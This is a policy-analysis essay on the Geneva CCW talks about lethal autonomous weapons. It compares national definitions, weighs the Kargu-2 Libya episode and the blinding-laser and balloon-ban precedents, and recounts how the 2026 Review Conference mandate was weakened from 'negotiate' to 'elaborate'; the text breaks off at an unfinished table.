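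China insisted that this classification did not settle the definition of LAWS, and China's *Working paper* (2025) for a later CCW meeting offers no new definition. Still, a government that wants to regulate acceptable autonomous weapons has little reason to keep claiming that autonomous weapons do not exist. Some weapons also fit neither class. For example, a weapon that attacks only enemy radars but that nobody can call back after launch is not indiscriminate enough to be unacceptable, but it is not acceptable either, because people cannot suspend it.

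British policy has shifted its focus from what the machine understands to the role of the human. The Cove's *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, on the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes a British defence publication of November 2024 that requires "appropriate human oversight", while the wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases set a standard for using a weapon but do not define autonomous weapons. However, an officer can apply them to a drone that understands nothing, which the old doctrine did not allow.

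The American definition has hardly changed. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to "a human operator" and the 2023 version to "an operator". Dropping "human" matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), which criticises the directive on other grounds, treats the definition as preserved. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year.

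*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, proposes that that update also cover software. The term "autonomous weapon system" would then include a program that picks targets and assigns drones to them, even if each drone only follows orders. This is a large extension, since nobody could find the weapon by inspecting the drones.

In Geneva, states had still not agreed on any definition by March 2026. The Group of Governmental Experts (2018) had recorded the main difficulty, noting that autonomy "is a spectrum", that one weapon can have different degrees of it in different functions, and that a threshold based on technical criteria alone would therefore be hard to set. To avoid this problem, the United States had already proposed in its paper *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) that the group identify characteristics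 instead of negotiating a definition.

### Four weapons under four definitions

Phalanx, which American forces use on ships and on land, is a rapid-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that attacks radars, is a *loitering munition*, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. The Switchblade 600, from the American company AeroVironment, is the example here of a drone with autonomous terminal guidance. In its earlier versions, an operator flew it and chose the target, and the onboard system could then pursue that target even if the radio link failed.

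| Weapon | US directive | Britain, 2017 | France, 2016 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | In. It selects and fires at incoming threats, and a supervising crew makes no difference | Out. It does not grasp anyone's intent | Out. A crew supervises it | Out. The crew can stop it, and it does not evolve |
| Harpy | In, arguably. It finds its own radar to attack | Out. Homing in on a radar signal takes no grasp of intent | Probably out. Nobody validates the strike, but it looks automatic by French standards | Out. It attacks radars, not everything it meets |
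| Kargu-2 | Disputed. In if it can choose its own targets | Out. Recognising a target is not grasping intent | Probably out. It may work without a data link, but nothing shows that it teaches itself | Out. Nothing shows that it attacks regardless of target |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Out. The operator has selected the target | Out. It pursues the target it has been given | Out. A person flies it until the final dive | Out. A person controls most of the task |

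Most of these entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions. The Red Cross definition gives the same results as the American one. Russia's 2018 approach excludes all four weapons because they already exist.

American officials accept the entry for Phalanx. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, as saying that the department had used autonomous systems "for decades" and citing Phalanx and the Navy's Aegis destroyers as examples. So the United States had the weapons by its own internal definition, although Wareham's report on the April 2016 meeting lists it among the states affirming that they did not exist yet. It was not necessarily being dishonest, because it had never accepted that definition as the meaning of LAWS in Geneva.

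The Harpy is harder than Phalanx to reconcile with the claim that autonomous weapons don't yet exist. Unlike Phalanx, which responds to attacks, the Harpy searches for its target. Its operator chooses a kind of target and an area, and the drone finds the particular radar. France could exclude it only by calling it automatic, but whether a machine is automatic depends on how much it adapts, which is a matter of degree.

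The table also doesn't show whether a weapon counts as autonomous when its crew leaves the autonomous mode switched off. The directive suggests that it does, because it covers weapons that *can* select targets and generally requires senior approval for those with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Just Security instead says that a weapon is fully autonomous if it is both able *and authorised* to select and engage targets by itself. It gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each strike. On Just Security's reading, the Altius is a potentially autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one. Two people can therefore agree on what the drone can do and how it is used, but disagree about whether it is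 autonomous under the directive.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The facts about the Kargu-2 are also in dispute. In 2021 a UN panel's report to the Security Council on the war in Libya described the possible use of autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's summary, Libyan government forces used the Kargu-2 against supply convoys and retreating enemy fighters, and the drone could engage them without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded it had been fully autonomous. STM rejects this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

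A missing data connection does not show whether the operator or the software chose the target. The Switchblade can also lose its link and still hit the vehicle its operator picked. Establishing that a Kargu-2 acted autonomously would require evidence from a particular attack, such as the drone's log or the crew's testimony, that the software found and selected the target. The panel's report did not establish that this happened or that an autonomous attack killed anyone. People who cite Libya as the first time a robot decided to kill a human go beyond the evidence.

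STM's denial does not settle the matter either. The company has a reputation to protect, and its account of how customers should use the drone is weak evidence of how soldiers used it in a civil war. Autonomous use was possible but remains unproven.

The use of a Kargu-2 in Libya matters less to whether autonomous weapons exist than its fame suggests. Under the functional definitions, such weapons had already existed for decades, while under the narrow ones, even a confirmed autonomous attack in Libya would probably not have shown that they exist.

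A newer drone has produced a similar disagreement. Just Security says that autonomous weapons "are not theoretical" and cites the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, with the same V2U. By autonomy CSIS means that people give the system a goal and it works out the rest: it plans a route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike. This is close to the old British standard, while Just Security is applying the Pentagon's. They may not disagree about the drone at all. (CSIS is not consistent on this. Later in the same analysis it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".)

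### The dispute over narrow and broad definitions

Critics say the narrow definitions describe a weapon nobody would want, and China's 2018 list of five characteristics supports them. No sane commander would order a machine that kills regardless of target and that nobody can switch off. Since a weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify, a manufacturer could avoid a ban by adding an off switch. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on this weapon would add little. China's 2022 paper says the characteristics of unacceptable systems are "not limited to" the five. If that means a weapon must meet further conditions to qualify, the category could shrink even more.

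A narrow definition also undermines the argument it is supposed to support. If LAWS are only the machines on China's list, it may well be true that none exist, but that shows only that states can do without rules on those machines, not on the Harpy or a drone that selects its own targets. Governments that used the non-existence argument wanted to avoid rules on a much wider range of weapons, so they had to define LAWS narrowly to say that none existed and broadly to say that no rules were necessary.

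Defenders of narrow definitions have good reason to worry that a treaty banning every weapon able to select and attack targets by itself would take away a ship's best protection against missiles, since the crew may have only seconds to respond. It is hard to see what civilians would gain if navies had to switch off Phalanx, an automated gun that shoots down incoming missiles, although Russia's claim that existing systems are always properly selective is too convenient to take on trust.

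The American directive counts defensive systems of this kind as autonomous weapons, but exempts them from the special senior review if an operator supervises them, they attack equipment rather than people, and they defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. States could write a treaty in the same way, with a definition that settles which weapons it covers and separate provisions that settle how strictly it treats each kind. The worry about defensive systems is therefore a good objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but a much weaker one to a treaty that prohibits some and regulates the rest. In November 2017 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control suggested instead defining the weapons by their lack of meaningful human control. A well-supervised Phalanx might then fall outside the definition, though people would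 have to agree on what "meaningful" meant.

A government might still prefer a definition that leaves out its missile defences. If they were included, it could not be sure of getting the exemption it wanted under the consensus rule, and other states would start asking questions about them. The Red Cross had asked governments in 2016 to explain how people controlled the systems they had deployed, and *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* thought it unlikely that the most advanced militaries would share such details. The Red Cross did not consider defensive systems a problem in themselves, but it expected future autonomous weapons to develop out of them, perhaps through changes that outsiders could not see. An autonomous version of the American Reaper drone, for instance, would differ from the piloted one in its software but could look identical from outside. If autonomous weapons do develop this way,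 a definition that excludes everything already in service will miss them.

Broad definitions also have a drawback for campaigners. Under such a definition, Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon, which refutes the claim that none exist. But the campaign mainly feared machines that could not tell soldiers from civilians, and a gun firing at a missile over open sea seldom has to make that distinction. The Harpy is better evidence because it searches for its own targets, but those targets are radars. The Kargu-2 is the only one of the four weapons in the table that may have selected human beings by itself, and the evidence for it is the weakest of the four.

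## Whether a weapon can be banned before it is built

Governments that thought it too early for rules often assumed that nobody can define or assess a weapon that does not exist. Campaigners' counterexample was the CCW's own Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons. The parties adopted it on 13 October 1995, although no army had used such a laser in battle. *Minority of states delay effort to ban killer robots*, published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in March 2019, still relied on this precedent. But calling the ban "pre-emptive" understates how far engineers had developed the lasers.

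### The ban on blinding lasers

Protocol IV forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. It also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone, but not to produce them. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, even if a beam sometimes blinds somebody, provided they take feasible precautions such as training.

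In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that there was little discussion, because most states knew nothing of the research and "thought that such weapons were science-fiction". Sweden tried again at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987, with no more success.

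Between 1989 and 1991, some years before blinding laser weapons went on sale, the Red Cross held four meetings to find out whether the worry about them was justified. It asked laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons, what the beams would do to the eye, and how blindness compared with other war wounds. Governments opposed to regulation had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

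By 1995, however, blinding lasers existed. That spring the Chinese company Norinco marketed a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to find and jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person from up to a kilometre away. British warships had carried a "Laser Dazzle Sight" in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck counts as the only blinding laser anyone had deployed. The protocol therefore came after blinding lasers had been built, but before they were mass-produced or used in battle.

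This makes the laser case a weaker answer to Russia's 2017 complaint that there were no working samples of LAWS. Delegates in 1995 had samples, and Doswald-Beck thinks that the Chinese and American devices helped supporters of the ban. The devices ended the indifference of ministries that had expected such weapons "only in the distant future - if at all". Several governments took much the same view of autonomous weapons in 2016. The earlier forecast's failure does not show that theirs was wrong, but it is a reason to ask what research a government has looked at before it calls a weapon remote.

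The United States changed sides late in the negotiations. In January 1995 it was the only state to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July, and on 1 September the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, announced his support for a ban on lasers designed to blind. The Army was ordered to stop the rifle-mounted system on 5 October, the day negotiators finished the text.

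### Whether the precedent carries over

*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) sets out the fullest case against using the laser ban as a model. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, had studied which weapons bans succeeded, and she combined her findings with those of a similar study by Sean Watts. The combined list has twelve conditions that favour a ban. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have other ways to do the same job, if people understand the weapon's effects and if the ban has a clear scope.

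Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. They could even build lasers to kill people, though not to blind them, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre". In her view, autonomous weapons clearly met only one condition, that they alarmed people enough to sustain a campaign.

Crootof's argument does not help a government that says the weapons do not exist, because she thinks armies already use them and that this is part of why a ban would be difficult. Her argument is also about whether a ban would succeed, not whether one could be written. She did want new rules, and proposed a framework convention on autonomous weapons with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

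Russia's objection to such precedents, that LAWS are a much wider and less understood class of weapons, has considerable merit. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch paper that argues for the laser protocol as a model, concedes that blinding lasers were a certain type of weapon, whereas fully autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform warfare. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, regards even landmines and cluster munitions as relatively narrow classes. A doctor could also predict fairly well what a laser would do to a retina, since that depends largely on the beam and the distance. The effects of an autonomous weapon are harder to predict because they depend on its software and on who is nearby.

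Human Rights Watch argued that these differences made an early ban more urgent. That may be true, but urgency does not make a class of weapons easier to define. A better answer to Russia is that states need not ban the whole class. Lasers also had many uses, from guiding bombs to surgery, and negotiators banned only one. Human Rights Watch (2021) later took a similar approach to autonomous weapons, proposing that states prohibit those that target people or that nobody meaningfully controls, and regulate the rest. Russia's objection is much weaker against a ban on machines that select people as targets, because delegates can understand that category without knowing how the software will work. They would still have to decide whether the ban covers machines that target tanks with crews inside.

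States have banned a wide and poorly understood class of weapons before, and Russia proposed the ban. In a circular of December 1898, Russia suggested that the first Hague Peace Conference prohibit dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and people speculated a great deal about what aircraft might do in future wars. On 29 July 1899, states adopted the *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons* for a term of five years. It also covered new methods of a similar nature, and so applied to aeroplanes more than four years before the Wright brothers flew one.

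The ban ended on 4 September 1905, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons* (1907) renewed it until the close of a third Hague peace conference. That conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force, but it did not stop air forces from bombing cities in the First World War.

States can therefore write a rule about weapons that do not exist yet, but it is much less certain that they will keep to it. The balloon ban is a discouraging example. States gave up almost nothing by accepting it while aircraft were of little use for bombing, and it failed once aircraft became useful. Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers, has lasted, and Crootof knew of no violation of it by 2015, but armies had never badly needed those weapons.

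### Premature negotiations and late definitions

In his April 2016 speech on the five "fallacies" of the talks, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch also rejected the claim that formal talks or negotiations were premature. He said the CCW's parties had already done as much preparatory work on autonomous weapons as they had on landmines, blinding lasers or cluster munitions before starting formal work on those.

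The formal talks on lasers were brief. The government experts who prepared the 1995 conference discussed possible new protocols in one session of their third meeting and gave lasers two working sessions at the fourth. The conference itself set aside four half-days. By contrast, delegates had been discussing autonomous weapons for about a week a year since 2014. But much of the preparation on lasers had taken place in the Red Cross's own meetings, and hours of discussion are a poor measure of agreement. Before the 1995 conference opened, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol and only the United States had opposed one. In 2016, only fourteen states were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

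The laser talks support Goose's point that negotiators usually settle definitions last. At the conference, delegates were still arguing about the word "specifically" in "specifically designed". The French took it to mean that blinding was the weapon's only purpose, the British preferred "primarily", and the Americans thought it covered a weapon for which blinding was one of several functions. The Red Cross urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and by the final session they had agreed.

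They also disagreed about what counted as blindness. A specialist told them that the usual eye-chart test measures how blurred a person's vision is, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. They kept the eye-chart figure because it was the only internationally recognised measure, and added a description in words.

These were real disputes, but all the negotiators could picture the device. All three readings of "specifically" would have covered a laser built only to blind. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, governments disagreed about whether the subject included a gun that American ships had carried for decades. Negotiators can define a weapon late in the talks if they share some clear examples of what they want to ban. Brazil said in 2016 that the Geneva talks lacked such examples.

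### The question about "best practices"

By 2019 some governments were proposing measures short of a treaty, including guiding principles, codes of conduct and collections of military "best practices". Mary Wareham responded for the campaign in Geneva that June. In her *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she asked why states would discuss "best practices" if the CCW's position was that the weapons "don't yet exist".

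If the absence of LAWS made a ban premature, it should have made a guide to using them even more premature. States can prohibit something nobody has done, but a government that offers to share its best practices for LAWS implies that it has some experience with them, because a practice is something people already do.

A government could fairly reply that it meant the practices armies already have for reviewing new weapons. The United States similarly defended its 2012 directive as a procedure for acquiring weapons. But if the government meant its practices for using systems already in service, it would be conceding that some of the relevant weapons existed.

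Wareham also had a more practical worry, that governments would use weak measures to justify further investment in autonomous weapons. She noted that Russia had recently submitted a paper on the "potential opportunities" of military uses of LAWS, and that Australia had submitted one on controlling and applying autonomous weapons.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Article 36's *Science, technology and weaponization* (2017), a discussion paper for CCW delegates, opens with a quotation about having to make decisions when no informed decision is possible. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that early in a technology's life, "when it can be controlled", people do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and that by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling,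 *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

A technology becomes harder to control because people adapt to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on Collingridge's problem, describes how institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology and how groups form with an interest in keeping it. An army that buys a weapon also trains crews for it, signs maintenance contracts and may retire whatever the weapon replaces.

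Russia and the campaign each relied on half of Collingridge's dilemma. Russia's complaint about poor understanding matches his reason for thinking early control is hard to justify. Human Rights Watch's *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016) called for a ban before the technology "enters military arsenals", which reflects his reason for thinking late control is hard to achieve. Neither side could refute the other by citing him, because the dilemma does not establish whether acting too early is worse than acting too late. Crootof's conditions for a successful ban conflict in the same way. A ban is more likely to succeed if people understand the weapon's effects, which takes time, and if no army has integrated the weapon into its forces, which becomes less likely as time passes.

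Collingridge thought some control was still possible. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open, so that society does not rely on any one of them, and preferring choices that people can correct if they turn out badly. They add that experience of similar decisions may help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the technology. If so, negotiators can learn something from landmines and lasers despite the differences between the weapons.

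Some treaties are also easier to correct than others. The 1899 balloon ban was set to lapse after five years unless states renewed it, and the 1995 conference left production and the definition of blindness open for later meetings to reconsider. A similar temporary ban on some autonomous weapons would require governments to give up much less than a permanent one. But under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state could block its renewal, perhaps just as the weapons were becoming useful.

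### Waiting or acting early

Waiting makes most sense if an early rule is likely to be a bad one. During the laser talks, Britain warned that one draft would force it to restrict ordinary military lasers and so make other weapons less accurate. Negotiators could deal with this because they knew what those lasers were for, but negotiators on autonomous weapons cannot write an exception for a useful system that nobody has thought of yet. Russia made this argument in 2018, when it warned against "hasty decisions" and noted that society's attitude to a technology can change with experience. It also shared the American view that autonomy could make strikes more accurate, and gave guided bombs as an example.

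An early rule may also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. Protocol IV exempts incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck pointed out that a laser aimed at a pair of binoculars would leave them undamaged but blind the soldier holding them. She argued that this would be deliberate blinding, which the exemption does not cover, but a government that wanted such a weapon might read the text differently. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same kind of gap, and governments could then defend a harmful weapon as compliant.

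Both are good reasons to word a rule carefully and to start with a narrow one. They justify putting off *all* rules only if states expect to learn something specific by waiting and will still be willing to act on it.

States may not be willing to give up autonomous weapons once they have built them, and this is the main reason to act early. In March 2019 the campaign named Australia, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as states that opposed a new treaty while investing heavily in weapons with less human control. A ban would cost these states more as their spending grew. The United States could easily cancel its rifle-mounted laser because the Army did not yet depend on it and had other lasers for targeting and measuring distances. A state that had built its air defences or drone forces around autonomous weapons would find it much harder to give them up.

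States can ban a weapon already in use, as they did in 2008 when they adopted a treaty against cluster munitions, which armies had used for decades. By 2021, 110 states had joined. The United States had not, though by Human Rights Watch's count it had carried out only one cluster munition strike since the treaty's adoption. A late treaty may therefore restrain even a state that refuses to sign it. But by then the weapon has already injured people, and much of what governments know about its effects comes from those injuries. In 1994 the Red Cross put soldiers blinded by chemical weapons in the First World War on the cover of its brochure about lasers, and urged governments to act before large numbers of people were blinded again.

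## What states argued once such weapons were in use

In November 2026 the head of Brazil's delegation told the CCW's Seventh Review Conference that the discussion was "not about a weapon of the future", as quoted in *Машинальный ответ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The delegate said that the weapons were already in use and that the world was late in writing rules for them. Ten years earlier, Brazil had been reminding delegates that the weapon they were trying to define did not yet exist.

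No government that reporters quoted at the 2026 conference said that the weapons did not exist. Delegates did much of their work behind closed doors, so someone may have said it there, and a government using a definition as narrow as China's in 2018 could have said it honestly. But opponents of a treaty no longer relied on the claim in public, and they still opposed a treaty.

### The reasons that remained

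The non-existence argument had carried less and less weight in the CCW's own decisions for some years. In December 2021 the parties told the Group of Governmental Experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the convention's existing protocols (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2023 they went further and asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", in the words its chair read out at the last session (UN transcript, 2026).

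Russia and the United States did not block either decision. Drafting elements of an instrument on a weapon is hard if nobody can define or assess it, so by 2023 both states had in practice stopped insisting that such work was impossible because the weapon did not exist. They had conceded nothing about whether the instrument would be binding.

The demand for a definition also lost some of its force. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN preparatory meeting (2026). That same day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported doubts that states would agree on anything. According to Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026), the final report contained agreed basic concepts on the weapons' definition and use. These were less than a finished definition,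 but they partly answered Brazil's old worry that negotiators had no shared understanding of their subject at all.

That left the opponents arguing mainly that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The United States, Russia and Israel all took this position, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters story from the day the Review Conference opened.

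Two Russian officials set out the argument. In October Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, said that Russia did not support efforts by "radically minded states" to secure an immediate ban. He said international law applied fully to the weapons and already contained a wide range of limits that make warfare more humane. His deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, said on 16 November that Russia "does not share the view that the time has come" for restrictions or prohibitions beyond existing law, and that he saw no need to revise or adapt that law for autonomous weapons. RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026) reported his remarks and said that Russia considered new limits premature.

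In 2017 Russia called the lack of working samples the main problem in the discussion. Neither official mentioned samples in 2026. Russia had already shifted its emphasis in a 2024 working paper, which argued, according to Jurist's summary, that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and must keep to consensus. Russia cited the paper again at the Review Conference. As the weapons improve, the argument from missing samples gets weaker and the argument from defence interests gets stronger, because a state has a defence interest in a weapon only if the weapon is useful or soon will be.

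Kommersant reported that Russia, the United States, Israel and several other countries found the demand for a protocol "premature and excessive". The phrase is the newspaper's own, and delegates may not have used it, but it describes what Vorontsov said fairly well. It also joins two complaints that don't belong together, since waiting a few years may make a premature demand a good one but won't make an excessive demand reasonable.

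Vorontsov's own reasoning has the same problem. He spoke of Russia's position "at the moment" and of whether the time had come, which suggests that it might come later. But if existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation, waiting will not create a need for new rules. Some event would have to show that the law was inadequate, such as a series of unlawful attacks for which no court could hold anyone responsible. The Russian officials named no such event. In 2017 Russia had at least implied one that was possible in principle, the production of a working sample.

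The United States preferred voluntary guidelines to binding rules, and its argument had never depended much on the weapons not yet existing. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. After that, American diplomats could hardly have called autonomous warfare hypothetical, and there is no sign that they tried.

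### The campaign's change of tense

Campaigners and their opponents had once agreed that autonomous weapons lay in the future. In May 2025 Stop Killer Robots told the UN that these weapons were no longer "seen as a future problem" and cited reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said after the Review Conference that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle," was being deployed on the battlefield.

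Van Rooijen's phrase covers more than autonomous weapons. The targeting cycle includes software that recommends targets to an officer, who then decides whether to strike. A weapon that receives its target this way is not autonomous under the Red Cross definition, however little thought the officer gives to the recommendation. The use of such software in Gaza therefore does not show that a weapon there selected and attacked people by itself, though there may be good reasons to regulate the software.

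According to InternetUA's *Автономна зброя на фронті* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from AI and other advanced technologies, said that lethal autonomous weapons were no longer science fiction. She pointed to media reports that the first fully autonomous systems were in use in Ukraine. The Reuters report that quoted her itself stated only that *semi-autonomous* weapons had been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch described machines deciding who lives and who dies as still to come, calling this a "dystopian reality that is fast approaching".

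In November 2026, campaigners did not fully agree on whether the weapons they feared most had arrived. They didn't need to, because the treaty they now wanted would cover both weapons already in service and future ones.

### Supporters and proposals before the conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), over 40 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft text at the start of the expert group's first session that year, and over 70 did by the end of the week, after a group of African states and others joined the call. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) also counted over 70 states, of which 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the convention's membership.

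Midway through the Review Conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a larger figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. Some of the growth since August may therefore come from more generous counting, although a government's willingness to be counted as open to a treaty also matters.

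On 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports these results and presents the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. Løvold favours a treaty and writes a newsletter on the laws of war for the organisation Lex International. The vote is good evidence of support for controls but weaker evidence of support for *binding* rules, because a government that wanted only guidelines could also vote for "an instrument".

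The conference considered several timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days of negotiations, split evenly over two years, and a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots backed a one-year limit and said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

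The United States wanted a five-year mandate, lasting until the next Review Conference in 2031, to work on a non-binding agreement on guidelines. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reported this plan as the conference opened, and American delegates proposed it on the first day.

### The procedural dispute

Before anyone could discuss these proposals, Russia objected to the speaking rights of observers. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps, ended without adopting their agendas because Russia would not agree to them unless observers' speaking rights were cut back. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that,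 under Russia's conditions, observers would speak only in one segment at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop.

Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that it would let one delegation override the president of the conference. The United States also objected to the Russian conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty did not act together on this issue.

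When the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. According to Stanciuc, who draws on reporting by Politico and NPR, Russia kept the observers out, and delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

The dispute is poor evidence of what Russia thought about autonomous weapons, or of an attempt to avoid rules on them. Russia had made the same demand at two meetings on other weapons the week before, and its complaint about the EU was specific and clearly sincere, whatever its merits. Still, the dispute used up time that a five-day conference could hardly spare, and it shows how much damage a single state can do to the talks for reasons unconnected with their subject.

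### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the text after that and is the most detailed account of the final days.

By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, the UN's mark for disputed wording. Delegates had suggested "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". They had also rewritten the document's purpose so that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". That change built the opponents' argument into the mandate, since a text that mostly codifies existing law makes sense only if existing law is nearly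 enough.

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed sure what that was, because the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. During the night the supporters of a treaty made further concessions. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. The next version dropped that presumption.

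At about two in the morning, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", even though it is party to this convention, whose full title begins with the words "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and an hour later the negotiators announced a deal.

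The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. The parties did not mention a legally binding instrument in the decision, and they put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding text until the drafting is done.

Russia and the United States got most of the blame for this outcome, but other governments contributed to it. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat said that the countries pressing for rules softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Because decisions required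 consensus, governments with milder doubts could rely on Russia to block proposals.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement". The wording gives each of them some support. The parties used the same verb as in 2021, but the group's task is now more definite. In 2021 it was to elaborate "possible measures" and after 2023 only to formulate "elements", whereas it now has to produce an instrument, so a state that blocks it in 2028 will be blocking a finished draft. But the mandate requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop any binding text as easily in 2028 as in 2026. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Even before the conference began, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the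 Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If that is true, nothing Brazil or the Red Cross said about the battlefield that week could have changed Russia's answer.

### Whether non-existence was a pretext

Human Rights Watch suspected as early as 2016 that the recurring objections might be meant to slow the talks, and the events of 2026 seem to confirm this. Governments had said that rules were unnecessary because the weapons did not exist, but the same governments kept opposing rules after the weapons appeared. A campaigner could reasonably infer that the weapons' absence had never been the real reason.

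The inference needs checking separately for each government, because the states that denied the weapons' existence before 2020 later took very different positions.

| State | Position before 2020 | Position in autumn 2026 |
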